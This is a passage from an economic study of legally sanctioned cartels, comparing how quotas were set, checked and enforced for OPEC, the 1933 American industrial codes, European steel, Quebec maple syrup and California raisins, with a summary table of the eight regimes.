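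Smith shows that the same problem affects many attempts to decide whether OPEC is a cartel. Competitive producers expand until the cost of another barrel equals the price, while a cartel stops sooner, so a researcher needs to know that cost to tell the two apart. Suppose that Saudi Arabia alone restricts output and has 12 per cent of the market, where the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and the elasticity of everyone else's supply is 0.3. Saudi Arabia then faces a demand elasticity of about 6.4, and its most profitable restriction leaves the cost of another barrel at 84 per cent of the price, compared with 100 per cent under competition. Cost estimates for OPEC members have a standard error of around half their value. With estimates this imprecise, Smith's formula implies that a standard test would detect the restriction only about one time in ten.

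Smith used a test that does not depend on costs, counting how often a producer's output moved in the opposite direction to the rest of its group between 1973 and 2001. Competitive producers should do this about half the time by chance, and members of a smoothly run cartel more often, as they shift production among themselves. Producers outside OPEC moved against their group in 46 per cent of months, but OPEC members in only 33 per cent. Smith concludes that OPEC is a "bureaucratic cartel", whose members cooperate but find it so hard to renegotiate their shares that they mostly change output together or not at all. His monthly data suggest that quotas made renegotiation harder, perhaps because they forced members to settle each country's share explicitly. The test does not measure any effect on the price, and shocks specific to OPEC members could also make their output move together.

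The events of 1985 and 1986 are stronger evidence that restraint affected the price. Members added about 4 million barrels a day, roughly 7 per cent of world supply, and the price more than halved. Saudi Arabia had accounted for much of the earlier restraint, which fits Colgan's view that the country probably has some market power. Knowledge Problem's *OPEC* likewise says that Saudi Arabia could move prices somewhat because it alone was willing to keep spare capacity. When Iraq's invasion of Kuwait removed more than 4 million barrels a day from the market in 1990, Saudi Arabia used that capacity to replace most of the lost supply.

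Colgan calculates that OPEC members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6 per cent less oil than his model predicted, a shortfall equal to 2 per cent of the world market in 2009. He doubts that so little oil could matter much. But if the elasticity of demand is 0.2, withholding 2 per cent of world supply would raise the price by about 10 per cent until other producers responded.

### War and the quotas for 2027

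By late 2026, war had limited Gulf oil output more than the quotas had. The conflict between Iran and the United States had disrupted exports for months, and most Gulf members were still pumping well below their targets, according to MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026). Seven OPEC+ members said in November that shipping and insurance cost more than a third of the cargo's value. Output below quota is therefore not evidence that the Gulf members had become better at keeping agreements.

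OPEC+ finished reversing the voluntary cuts of 1.65 million barrels a day that some members had announced in April 2023. The last step, in September 2026, raised Kazakhstan's target by 10,000 barrels a day (Haidar, *Kazakhstan OPEC+ Oil Production Target Rises After Output Agreement*, 2026). Countries that couldn't reach their existing targets gained little from higher ones. The seven members remaining in the group that made the cuts then left their targets unchanged for December (Enerdata, *OPEC+ maintains crude oil production targets for December 2026*, 2026).

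There were eight until the United Arab Emirates left both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May, according to The Times of Central Asia's *OPEC*. It is now an outsider with some of the cheapest oil in the world and plans for a large expansion. Its departure also reduced the remaining members' market share.

Kazakhstan has stayed, but its energy minister said in November that it would put its national interests first while adhering to the deal. It plans to produce about 99 million tonnes of oil in 2027, according to Daryo's *Kazakhstan to Prioritize National Interests in OPEC+ Deal Compliance*. That is roughly 2 million barrels a day, compared with a target of 1.63 million. The real gap is probably smaller, because Kazakhstan's national figures usually include condensate, a light oil that the quotas exclude.

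OPEC+ hopes to settle the argument over baselines with an independent review of how much each member can produce, which would help determine the quotas for 2027. Birbayeva (2026), in *Kazakhstan and Six OPEC+ Countries Reaffirm Commitment to Oil Market Stability*, describes disagreements over some members' capacity, although Kazakhstan denied reports that it was unhappy with its own assessment. The seven countries' statement from their 29 November meeting gave no quotas for 2027. An outside review makes it harder for members to exaggerate their capacity, but it also gives them a reason to build more if they expect their next quota to depend on it. Landowners in East Texas had a similar incentive, and drilled thousands of unnecessary wells because each one came with a quota.

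## Limits on manufacturers: the American codes of 1933 and European steel quotas

One producer's crude oil or tin is much like another's, so a limit on quantity restricts most of the ways sellers can compete. Manufacturers can also compete on quality, packaging and delivery dates. The United States tried to restrain almost all of its manufacturers in 1933, and the European Community restrained its steel companies from 1980 to 1988. Both systems had the force of law, but American officials rarely punished anyone, while the European Commission, the Community's executive, had its own inspectors and could fine companies directly.

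### Codes of fair competition

The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, which first allowed a federal ban on hot oil, also exempted industries from antitrust law if they adopted a "code of fair competition". Its supporters blamed the Depression on cut-throat competition. In return, every code had to raise wages, which officials hoped would increase spending and create jobs.

Industries drafted the codes, usually through their trade associations. A new agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA), reviewed the drafts, and the President signed them into law. Taylor and Klein (2008), in *An Anatomy of a Cartel*, count 765 codes and supplements. More than 700 applications arrived in the first six weeks, so officials could not examine every clause. The early codes were therefore close to what an unrestricted cartel would have written.

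More than 400 codes required firms to file their prices with the industry's code authority and give notice of any change, which let rivals match a price cut before it won many customers. Other codes limited production more directly. The cotton textile code allowed mills to run their machines for only two 40-hour shifts a week, and the steel code banned new blast furnaces and new steelmaking capacity. Some set production quotas. The hosiery code required weekly reports on shipments and monthly reports on production, costs and stocks.

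### 155,102 complaints

Breaking a code was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $500 or six months in prison, and each day counted as a separate offence. At the minimum wage of 40 cents an hour that many codes set, $500 would pay for 1,250 hours of work. But the NRA could not impose these penalties itself.

A complaint against a firm went to one of the NRA's 54 local offices, which sent someone to investigate and persuade the firm to comply. If that failed, the local director invited the owner in to discuss the complaint. Only the national compliance director in Washington could impose a sanction, after a closed hearing, and a firm could still avoid it by promising to comply. Otherwise the firm received a telegram ordering it to hand over its Blue Eagle to the local postmaster. The NRA's lawyers had to refer the case to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission to seek a fine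 or a prison sentence.

Firms that complied with their code could display an emblem called the Blue Eagle. The government urged consumers to boycott firms without it, and Hugh Johnson, the head of the NRA, relied on this threat more than on fines. Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Maine announced that they would stop buying Ford cars when Henry Ford refused to sign the car industry's code.

The public soon lost interest. Taylor and Klein checked 200 newspaper advertisements a week and found the Blue Eagle emblem in as many as 44 per cent of them in the autumn of 1933, about 22 per cent in January 1934 and about 5 per cent a year later. In December 1933 the compliance board in Lincoln, Nebraska, resigned because Washington had done nothing about the cases the board had sent. The board estimated that only 30 per cent of the city's firms were complying, although nearly all displayed the emblem.

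Complaints about unfair trade practices peaked in April and May 1934. David Mason, who ran the lumber industry's code authority, wrote that violators grew bolder when they went unpunished and encouraged their neighbours to violate the code too. Few complaints reached a court. The NRA's lawyers feared that the courts would find the Act unconstitutional, so they prosecuted a few well-known firms and looked for sympathetic judges.

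| Stage, up to May 1935 | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints that local offices processed | 155,102 |
| Valid complaints that local offices handled themselves | 88,872 |
| Cases sent to Washington | 7,136 |
| Cases passed to the NRA's lawyers | 2,064 |
| Cases that reached court | 564 |

That is about one court case for every 275 complaints. In the four-firm example, a firm that cheats gains 225 a quarter. If its chance of being punished were 1 in 275, deterring it would take a penalty of about 62,000, or 155 quarters of honest profit.

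The codes also made it harder for firms to punish one another for cheating. A firm that cut its prices in retaliation might itself break the code, so honest firms had to wait for the federal government to act.

Taylor and Klein argue that enforcement was weak from the start. In their account, firms complied at first because they overestimated the risk of punishment, then lowered their estimates as they saw others go unpunished. Complaints were more common in periods when fewer advertisements carried the Blue Eagle emblem, with a correlation of −0.6. Taylor and Klein acknowledge that firms may instead have dropped the emblem because the codes were already failing. Mason's account of the lumber industry is more direct evidence for their explanation.

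The U.S. Supreme Court ended the codes in May 1935, in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. The case involved a Brooklyn poultry business convicted of breaking New York's live poultry code. The Court unanimously held that Congress had let the President make law without adequate standards, the same fault it had found in the hot oil ban that January. It also held that the firm's local sales were outside Congress's power over interstate commerce. Congress had replaced the hot oil ban within weeks, but it never revived the codes for industry as a whole.

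### Which codes reduced output?

*Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance* (Taylor 2007) compared monthly output in 66 industries with the terms of their codes. Output grew significantly more slowly while the codes were in force. Industries cut output most when their codes restricted new capacity, set production quotas or required firms to file data with a central board. Filing data helped hold output down only until the spring of 1934, when compliance collapsed.

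The last result makes sense if reports deter cheating only when firms expect someone to act on them. A ban on new capacity is easier to enforce because a new blast furnace is hard to hide. But industries chose their own terms, so those that already cooperated well may have written stricter codes. Schuldt and Taylor (2018), in *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance*, found that industries with a trade association before the Act were more successful at cutting output or raising prices.

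The codes may have made collusion easier even after they ended. Alexander (1994), in *The Impact of the National Industrial Recovery Act on Cartel Formation*, looked for the level of concentration (the share of an industry held by its largest firms) at which collusion becomes worthwhile. This threshold was 60 per cent in 1933. By 1935 it had disappeared, which suggests that firms could collude under the codes even in industries with no dominant companies. It reappeared in 1937 at only 38 per cent, perhaps because firms had learned to cooperate.

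*Another Look At The Impact Of The National Industrial Recovery Act* (Krepps, 1997) found no such change when using the same set of industries throughout. The codes also seemed to have no effect on the margin between prices and costs, which Krepps attributed to unenforceable clauses. Industries that had to file their prices did better, according to Taylor and Klein's summary of the same work.

Studies of single industries found clearer signs of collusion. Cement is expensive to transport, so a plant competes mainly with its neighbours and can charge more when their costs are high. Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013), in *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration*, looked for this pattern in data on individual plants from 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935. A plant's price rose with its nearest neighbour's costs before the Act but not under it, which suggests that the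 plants had stopped competing on price.

*Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?* (2014) found that macaroni makers' margins did not change, but their prices became more alike and responded less to costs. Because the codes raised wages as well as prices, firms could collude successfully without earning more on each sale, so a study that looks only at margins can miss collusion.

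### Europe's steel crisis

European steelmakers had built large new plants since the late 1960s, and demand for steel fell at the end of 1974. Governments subsidised the new plants without requiring companies to close old ones. In December 1976 the European Commission introduced voluntary production quotas and encouraged steelmakers to form an association, Eurofer, to manage them.

The voluntary quotas collapsed in 1980, when demand fell again. Independent Italian mills known as the Bresciani and some German companies, notably Klöckner, rejected their quotas, according to Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán (2021), in *Industrial policy and competition policy*. European mills were using 55 per cent of their capacity that year, down from 80 per cent in 1974.

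The Commission could make the quotas compulsory because governments had agreed in 1951 to Article 58 of the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*. The article let it limit each company's output in a "manifest crisis", with the assent of the member governments. The Commission declared such a crisis on 31 October 1980. Germany had resisted compulsory quotas but agreed once its own large steelmakers were in financial trouble.

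### Setting a company's quota

The Commission set a quota for each company every quarter, starting from its "reference output". According to *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl* (Reischl, 1981), the Commission found the company's highest rolled steel output for each month of the quarter in the three years to June 1980 and added these figures together. It then reduced the total by a set percentage for each group of products.

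Suppose a company's best October was in 1979, when it made 100,000 tonnes, its best November was in 1978, with 90,000, and its best December was in 1977, with 80,000. Its reference output for the last quarter is the sum of these, 270,000 tonnes. If the reduction is 15 per cent, its quota is 229,500 tonnes. In the system's first quarter, the planned reduction in crude steel was 14.2 per cent compared with a year earlier, according to Hansard (1980), the record of the British Parliament.

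Because the reference period had already ended, a company could not earn a larger quota by producing more, as landowners in East Texas had done by drilling more wells. It could get one if new equipment raised its capacity by more than 15 per cent above its 1979 level and the Commission had not objected to the investment. The German steelmaker Krupp asked for a larger quota after installing a new furnace. The Commission refused when it put the increase in capacity at 9.35 per cent, but agreed after putting it at 16.98 per cent for 1981.

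Under the quotas, a company also could not sell a larger share of its output within the Community than it had before the crisis, which stopped it from diverting exports to the protected home market. Companies could exceed their quotas for special steel containing 5 per cent or more alloying elements, unless it was stainless. Companies making less than 6,000 tonnes of special steels a quarter had no quota, but the Commission still monitored them. By 1983, companies could also transfer quotas to one another after notifying the Commission, so a mill with orders could use the quota of a mill without them.

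### Inspectors and fines

The European Commission recruited inspectors to check the output that steel companies reported. Its *Commission Decision No 2795/80/ECSC* (1980) required companies to show inspectors a record of every batch of steel, daily production figures and a book of stock movements. Companies also had to produce invoices for raw materials, electricity, gas, fuel oil and oxygen. The records had to cover the current year and the previous six. Inspectors could therefore compare the steel a company reported with the energy and oxygen it had bought, so a company hiding a large amount of production would have had to falsify its suppliers' invoices too.

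The treaty allowed fines of up to the full value of the excess steel, but the standard fine seems to have been 75 ECU a tonne (the ECU was the Community's unit of account, then worth about 61 British pence). Hansard (1983) lists the fines on 18 companies for exceeding their quotas in the first five quarters, with exact amounts for 15 of them. Eleven of those amounts are multiples of 75.

The fines came to about 45.6 million ECU, of which Klöckner's share was 33.4 million. At 75 ECU a tonne, the total represents about 600,000 tonnes of excess steel, less than 1 per cent of what the Community's mills produced in that time. More cases were pending, so the true excess was probably larger. The threat of a fine evidently did not deter Klöckner, which had already refused its voluntary quota, but few other companies seem to have exceeded their quotas on a similar scale.

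The main difference from the American codes was that the Commission could fine a company without going to court. It could also set quotas and inspect companies, and a company that disagreed had to sue, as Krupp did over its quotas within weeks of the start. The NRA needed a court to fine a violator, and it hesitated to bring cases because it might lose. The Commission also had far fewer companies to watch, all making steel, while the NRA had to police hundreds of industries.

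Compliance did not guarantee a good price. Steel prices fell sharply after 1981 even with the quotas in place, because demand remained weak.

### Imports and subsidies

Limits on European mills would have achieved little if foreign steel had replaced the output they cut. The Commission therefore negotiated agreements with other countries to limit their exports to the Community, much as the US government had limited oil imports to protect the Texas quotas. It also asked governments to monitor the prices at which importers bought and resold foreign steel.

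Subsidies were a harder problem, because the governments that had approved the quotas were also subsidising their own mills to keep them open. Each government hoped that another country's plants would close first. Germany, whose industry was mostly private, threatened duties on steel from neighbouring countries whose mills were heavily subsidised. In 1981 the governments agreed that companies could receive aid only if they reduced capacity and had a plan to become profitable, and that most aid would stop by the end of 1985.

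Governments still approved 37.8 billion ECU of aid between 1980 and 1985. More than 60 per cent of it went to keeping companies running, and only 6 per cent to the direct costs of closing plants. Four state-owned groups in Belgium, France, Italy and the United Kingdom received 78 per cent. According to Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán, the cost per tonne of capacity closed varied widely between countries.

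| Country | Hot-rolling capacity closed, million tonnes | Aid, million ECU | Aid per tonne closed, ECU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 7.2 | 13,479 | 1,872 |
| Germany | 6.7 | 3,844 | 571 |
| France | 6.1 | 9,141 | 1,488 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 5,640 | 1,038 |
| Belgium | 3.4 | 4,257 | 1,239 |
| Netherlands | 1.7 | 456 | 263 |

The rules also left room for misuse. In France, Italy and Luxembourg, the steel industry received more investment aid than it invested, so some of the aid may have covered losses. From the end of 1982, the Commission allowed companies to receive investment aid only after they had paid for the investment.

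### Closing plants and ending the quotas

By the end of 1986 the Community had closed 31.1 million tonnes of hot-rolling capacity, 18 per cent of its 1980 capacity. Steel employment in seven member countries fell from about 633,000 in 1980 to 442,000 in January 1985, according to figures in Hansard (1985). But Europe still had 21.7 million tonnes more hot-rolling capacity than it needed.

The conditions on aid probably did more to close plants than the quotas. By September 1982, after almost two years of compulsory quotas, governments had offered to close only 14 million tonnes of capacity. That December their ministers agreed to a target of 30 to 35 million, and the Commission then made further aid depend on closures. Quotas alone may have slowed closures, because they limited price competition between efficient and inefficient mills.

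In 1987 the Commission offered to keep the quotas until 1990 if Eurofer's members closed another 20 million tonnes of capacity, but they refused. The Commission had little else to offer because most subsidies were by then banned. The governments asked three outside experts to find the necessary closures, but the experts also failed and recommended phasing out the quotas.

The Community had already lifted quotas on coated sheet and reinforcing bar in 1986, galvanised sheet in 1987, and wire rod and merchant bar in January 1988. Ministers kept the quotas on the remaining products for another six months. To keep them longer, companies had to guarantee by 10 June that they would close plants, including 7.5 million tonnes of capacity for hot-rolled coil. The companies did not give the guarantees, and the system ended on 30 June 1988.

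The treaty made it easier to end the quotas than to keep them. If the Commission proposed ending them, only a unanimous vote of the governments could stop it. In the tin agreement, by contrast, Malaysia alone could block a lower price floor. Britain wanted the steel quotas to end because they prevented the British Steel Corporation, by then one of Europe's most efficient producers, from selling more. Kenneth Clarke, the British minister responsible, told Parliament that quotas appealed particularly to weaker steelmakers, which could keep more capacity open than a free market would support (Hansard, 1988).

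The end of the quotas did not bring another immediate collapse. Every large steel group that was still losing money in 1987 made a profit in 1988, except Italy's Finsider. Demand had recovered, and companies had closed many of their least efficient plants.

### Competing in other ways

Firms that cannot compete on price or quantity look for other ways to compete. American industries expected this when they wrote their codes, which contained about 130 kinds of rules on trade practices. Shoe manufacturers had to charge more if they used special boxes or labels, because a better box at the same price was a hidden discount. The ice code forbade firms to lure away one another's workers. Handkerchief makers could not describe a cheaper hem as "hand rolled".

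Taylor found that industries with more complex codes reduced output more, which suggests that closing such loopholes helped. But every extra rule gave the NRA something else to enforce, and it could barely enforce the rules on wages and prices.

In European steel, much of the rivalry moved from companies to governments, which competed through subsidies until the Community restricted those too. The Commission also regulated prices, and by 1988 certain steel products needed production certificates and accompanying documents to cross borders within the Community, according to *Irish Steel Limited* (1988), an Irish parliamentary committee report.

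Companies could still disguise a discount. In the same 1988 debate, the British MP Elliot Morley reported allegations that Italian mills were promising delivery dates they could not meet and then paying customers a penalty for lateness. If a mill sold steel for 300 ECU a tonne and paid a 5 per cent penalty, the customer would pay a net 285 ECU, but the invoice would show the official price. Clarke had heard similar allegations, but Morley admitted evidence was hard to find.

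An inspector checking furnaces and electricity bills would not notice a hidden discount. But the discount would do limited damage while the quotas were binding, because a mill already selling its full quota could not legally supply the extra customers a lower price attracted. Hidden discounts mainly help a mill that cannot sell its full quota at the official price.

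## Quebec maple syrup and California raisins

Europe's compulsory steel quotas lasted less than eight years, but two farming schemes lasted for decades. Quebec has set quotas for maple syrup producers since 2004. In the United States, a 1949 federal order let officials make raisin growers hand over part of their crop, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the government had to pay for what it took.

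### A vote that binds everyone

Producers make maple syrup by boiling sap collected from maple trees in spring. The harvest depends heavily on the weather, but the syrup keeps well. During the 1990s Quebec's output grew faster than its sales, and by 2000 it had a surplus of 15 to 22 million pounds. Eight companies controlled 90 per cent of the bulk market. According to Gagné's *Maple syrup production in Quebec*, a study by Quebec's farmers' union, these companies filled their warehouses cheaply after good harvests, so they didn't need to buy after bad ones.

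Quebec law lets the producers of a crop adopt a "joint plan" by referendum, which then binds all of them, including those who voted against it. In December 1989, 84 per cent of maple producers voted for a plan that made their federation their only representative in dealings with buyers. The federation created a reserve in 2000, took over bulk sales in 2002 and introduced quotas in 2004. A provincial regulator, the Régie des marchés agricoles et alimentaires, approves the federation's rules and settles disputes. The Government of Canada's *Quebec Maple Sap and Maple Syrup Order* (1993) extended the federation's authority to bulk syrup that leaves the province.

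### Quotas that allow a surplus

The *Règlement sur le contingentement des producteurs et productrices acéricoles* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2021) requires every producer covered by the plan to have a quota. Farms may sell syrup directly to consumers in containers of up to 5 litres, but all bulk syrup must go through the federation. Each February the federation announces what percentage of the total quota it wants farms to produce that year, based on expected sales and the size of the reserve.

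If a farm has a basic quota of 10,000 kilograms and the percentage is 90, its quota for the year is 9,000 kilograms. The farm can legally make 12,000 kilograms, but it has to deliver the extra 3,000 to the federation, which can store the syrup until a worse year.

The federation pays Quebec's producers only as their syrup sells, so when there is a surplus, they wait for their money and bear much of the cost themselves. In the tin agreement, the buffer stock paid for surplus tin at once, which removed much of the incentive to produce less.

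A farm that regularly exceeds its basic quota can get a larger one. East Texas had a similar rule, and landowners there drilled thousands of useless wells to benefit from it. The federation avoids this by calculating the new quota as the farm's average yield per tap multiplied by the number of taps that already have a quota, so adding unauthorised taps doesn't increase it. A forest engineer must also update the GPS boundaries of each farm's maple stand at least every ten years.

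### One seller

In Stigler's theory, members of a price-fixing cartel have to guess from their lost sales whether a rival is giving secret discounts. Quebec's federation doesn't have to guess, because producers can't have bulk customers of their own, and any private sale of a barrel breaks the rules whatever the price. Inspectors grade all bulk syrup, about 250,000 barrels a year, so an ungraded barrel in a buyer's warehouse is evidence of such a sale. Buyers are also easier to watch than farms. In 2017, five buyers controlled nearly 90 per cent of a market supplied by about 7,300 businesses (Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, 2017).

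Investigators can identify many sellers from one buyer's records. In February 2021, federation agents investigating an unauthorised buyer found a document listing syrup from a producer who had no quota for his trees. In *Décision 12780* (2024), the Régie des marchés agricoles et alimentaires du Québec concluded that he had sold the buyer 21 barrels (9,450 pounds) and ordered him to pay C$20,421.

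| Charge | C$ per pound | Total, C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid federation fees, with tax | 0.16 | 1,521 |
| Damages for bypassing the federation | 0.80 | 7,560 |
| Penalty for producing without a quota | 1.20 | 11,340 |
| All charges | 2.16 | 20,421 |

Quebec syrup was worth about C$2.96 a pound in 2021, so the charges probably came to less than three-quarters of its value. If he had delivered the syrup to the federation instead, he would have paid only the fees and the C$1.20 penalty. Assuming the illegal buyer paid as much as the federation would have, hiding the syrup saved him C$1.36 a pound if he got away with it and cost him an extra 80 cents a pound if he was caught. Hiding it would therefore have left him better off on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 63 per cent. The case also took nearly four years from the discovery of the document to the ruling, partly because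 bailiffs had trouble finding him.

Even so, many producers with unauthorised taps deliver their syrup openly. The federation handled more than 500 such cases in 2022 and 2023, according to the Régie's *Décision 12874* (2025). Half of those producers showed that their direct sales to consumers, which are exempt, exceeded the output of their unauthorised taps. The other half had sold some of the syrup through the federation and paid the penalty.

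The ruling concerned a dairy farm that had a quota for 2,924 taps but whose map showed 4,569. In 2022 the farm delivered almost twice its quota. The federation used the map and the farm's total harvest to estimate how much syrup came from unauthorised taps. It then subtracted direct sales and charged a penalty of C$4,146 on the remaining 3,455 pounds.

Direct sales are the hardest to check, because thousands of households buy the syrup. Farms must record each sale and keep invoices for seven years. The federation's bulletin Syrup Info (2007) reported that Quebec's Court of Appeal had rejected one producer's argument that the plan did not cover maple butter, lollipops and salad dressing made from its syrup. The federation has even had syrup seized from producers who refused to sell through the agency.

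### Over the border and out of the warehouse

The federation has less power over buyers outside Quebec. When it tried to stop Étienne St-Pierre, a processor in New Brunswick, from buying syrup outside the system, New Brunswick's Court of Appeal ruled that Quebec's limits did not apply there, according to Canadian Grocer's *New Brunswick maple syrup exporter wins case against Quebec regulator*. The Supreme Court of Canada (2015) refused to hear the federation's appeal.

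Producers inside Quebec have not had the same success. Angèle Grenier spent years in court seeking the right to sell her syrup to anyone she liked, and in 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear her case too. Quebec can therefore punish a producer that sells across the border, but it can't easily inspect the buyer's records. The Connally Act avoided this problem in the American oil states because, as a federal law, it applied on both sides of a state line.

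The largest known leak was a theft from the federation's own reserve. In August 2012 the federation reported that 5.9 million pounds of syrup worth C$17.8 million had been stolen, according to TheCourt.ca's *A Sticky Situation*. That was about 6 per cent of Canada's crop that year. The thieves had been removing syrup for months, and the federation found out by inspecting its barrels, not by noticing extra syrup on the market. Having a single seller makes illegal sales easy to prove, but someone still has to look for them.

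### More taps elsewhere

Quebec's quotas gave producers elsewhere room to grow. Census figures from Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada show the number of taps rising faster in neighbouring provinces.

| Province | Taps in 2011, millions | Taps in 2021, millions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | 40.6 | 48.7 | 20 per cent |
| Ontario | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33 per cent |
| New Brunswick | 1.9 | 3.5 | 86 per cent |

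By the federation's own figures, Quebec's output grew by 3.75 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015, while world demand grew by 4.6 per cent. Quebec's share of world production fell from roughly 77 per cent in 2011 to 73 per cent in 2020. It was about 72 per cent in 2025, when Quebec produced 102 million kilograms and the United States about 29 million.

The tin agreement's members had a similar share in 1980, five years before their cartel collapsed. Quebec was luckier, because demand for syrup kept growing while demand for tin fell. But the federation also issued more quota instead of leaving all the growth to outsiders. It was slow at first, since producers voted for an increase in 2014 but the resulting 5 million taps could start producing only in 2017. Since about 2020, the federation has added more than 21 million taps, enough to raise capacity by 50 per cent, according to *The world's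 biggest producer of maple syrup* (Ma, 2026).

These increases may have stopped the loss of market share. Quebec's output was 6 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2022, while American output was slightly lower. But weather affects both figures, so comparing two years is weak evidence.

### An empty reserve

The reserve has worked as its founders intended. Quebec's harvest fell by 41 per cent between 2022 and 2023, but its exports fell by only 6 per cent. CNN's *Facing shortages, Canada taps its strategic reserves of maple syrup* reported that the federation released about 50 million pounds, almost half of its reserve, after a poor spring in 2021.

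By October 2026 the reserve had no syrup left to release. American companies had stocked up in 2025 because they feared tariffs, and Canadian exports rose by almost 16 per cent that year. The federation's president, Luc Goulet, said the reserve had been "reduced to zero", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec's strategic maple syrup reserve running dry amid high demand* (2026). Ma reports that the federation expected it to be completely empty by February 2027. Both can be true if the remaining barrels already have buyers, as they did when CTV News visited for *Inside the world's maple syrup strategic reserve*. The three warehouses can hold about 218,000 barrels.

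Even a near-record harvest did not refill the reserves. *Quebec looks at a near record harvest and record sales* (Gregg, 2026) reports that Quebec made 229.5 million pounds of syrup in 2026 and that processors had bought 202 million pounds over the previous year. If about 85 per cent of the crop still goes to bulk sales, the federation received roughly 195 million pounds, slightly less than processors had bought.

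Another spring like 2023 would therefore cause a shortage. Goulet recalled that when syrup ran out in 2007 and 2008, customers switched to other sweeteners and some did not return. The federation now wants to increase production and is lobbying for access to public forests. Its quotas probably restrained output much more in the 2000s and early 2010s, when the reserve was filling up.

### Steadier incomes and their critics

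The main defence of the system is that it protects farmers from swings in the harvest and the price. Suppose buyers want 100 barrels a year and the harvest alternates between 120 and 80. The federation can use its reserve to sell 100 every year, which gives producers a steady income. According to the federation, the bulk price moved between C$1.30 and C$2.27 a pound in the years before the reserve. It later rose mostly in small steps, to about C$2.80 by 2015. Those prices are not adjusted for inflation, so they are better evidence of stability than of higher real incomes.

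Critics object to the delay in payment. When the Montreal Economic Institute published *Maple Syrup*, a critique of the system, the federation had not sold a complete harvest since 2009, and producers were still waiting for part of the money for later deliveries. A farmer with a loan to repay may prefer a lower price today to a higher one later. Grenier called the federation a monopoly that could make Quebec lose its market share, according to Canadian Grocer's *Top court declines to hear Quebec maple syrup case* (2017). Newcomers have also complained that the federation sometimes allocates new quota by lottery. The dairy farm with unauthorised taps applied in 2016 and lost the draw.

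Consumers presumably paid more while the federation held syrup back, although they benefited when it released the syrup in 2021. About 90 per cent of what processors buy goes abroad, so most of the people paying the higher price can't vote in Quebec. That may help explain why the system has met less political resistance than the coffee agreement did in the US Senate.

### The raisins the Hornes kept

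The American raisin reserve took part of the crop from growers outright. Each year a committee made up mostly of growers and packers decided what share of the crop to keep off the open market. Packers set those raisins aside, and the committee exported them, sold them for uses such as school lunches, or gave them away. Growers received any money left after the committee paid its expenses and export subsidies.

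In 2002–03 the committee took 47 per cent of the crop and paid growers less than the raisins had cost to produce. The next year it took 30 per cent and paid nothing. A grower who loses 30 per cent of a crop must sell the rest at a 43 per cent higher price to earn the same revenue.

Marvin and Laura Horne, California raisin growers, packed their own crop and refused to surrender any of it to the reserve. The government sent trucks to collect the raisins, and the Hornes turned them away. The Department of Agriculture then fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000. The reserve depended on packers to set raisins aside, so growers who packed their own crop could refuse, but they could not easily hide it.

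In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the reserve took private property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. A chance of later payment was not enough, and the government could not require growers to surrender some raisins as a condition of selling the rest. Five justices cancelled the fine. Three others agreed that the reserve was a taking but wanted a lower court to decide whether the higher price of the remaining raisins had already compensated the Hornes.

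The ruling did not outlaw farming cartels. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Court had upheld an earlier California raisin scheme against an antitrust challenge, and *Horne* did not overturn that decision. Chief Justice Roberts also accepted that a production limit might cost a grower as much as handing over raisins, but wrote that the Constitution treats the two differently. Quebec's rule that farms must deliver their surplus looks more like the raisin reserve than like a production limit, but Canada's constitution does not guarantee compensation when the government takes property. The Department of Agriculture removed the reserve from its raisin rules in 2018.

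## What the lasting cartels had in common

The raisin reserve lasted 66 years and the American industrial codes less than two, although federal law backed both. Government backing alone therefore doesn't explain why some sanctioned cartels last. The table compares the eight regimes.

| Regime | Who set quotas | What counted | Who checked | Penalty | Members' share | Response to outsiders | Main shock | How it ended |
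|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American oil, 1933–72 | State regulators, using federal forecasts | Output, then shipments | State inspectors, then a federal board | Fines, prison, seizure of oil | 73% of US output (1937) | Import limits from 1959 | Cheap foreign oil | Demand used up the spare capacity |
| Tin, 1956–85 | Producing and consuming countries | Exports | Exporting governments | Too weak to stop smugglers | 90% of world output, later 52% | None that worked | Recession, Brazilian mines | The Council ran out of money |
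| Coffee, 1963–89 | Exporting and importing countries | Stamped exports | Customs officers abroad | Refusal of the shipment | Over 95% of exports | Importers could limit their sales | Frost and drought in Brazil | Talks on a new agreement failed |
| OPEC, since 1982 | Member governments | Output | Trade journals, consultancies | Compensating cuts, price wars | 41% of world output (2009), about 55% with OPEC+ | Recruited Russia and others | Shale, pandemic, war | Still in force |
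| American codes, 1933–35 | Industries, with federal approval | Prices, machine hours, some output | Local NRA offices | Loss of the Blue Eagle, rarely a fine | Whole industries | Codes bound every firm | Firms stopped expecting punishment | Supreme Court ruling |
| European steel, 1980–88 | European Commission | Each company's output | Commission inspectors | Fines | The whole Community industry | Agreements to limit imports | Falling demand | Companies refused to promise more closures |
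| Quebec maple syrup, since 2004 | Producers' federation | Bulk syrup | The federation | Charges per pound | 72% of world output (2025) | More quota for members | Poor harvests | Still in force |
| California raisins, 1949–2015 | Committee of growers and packers | Share of crop set aside | Packers and the committee | Fine equal to the raisins' value, plus a penalty | All Californian growers | Export subsidies | Growers who refused to hand over raisins | Supreme Court ruling |

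Five conditions seem to have helped these regimes last. OPEC has survived for more than forty years without an outside enforcer or control over its competitors' sales, so a cartel evidently doesn't need all five.

### Counting output where members can't hide it

The coffee agreement best shows why it helps to count output at a point members do not control, because customs officers abroad did the checking. Texas switched from watching wells to checking shipments for much the same reason.

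The power to block a sale may have mattered more than an accurate count of output. OPEC members routinely exceed their quotas even though analysts soon notice. Those analysts can only report the excess, whereas a customs officer or the federal board in East Texas could stop shipments over the limit.

### An enforcer outside the group

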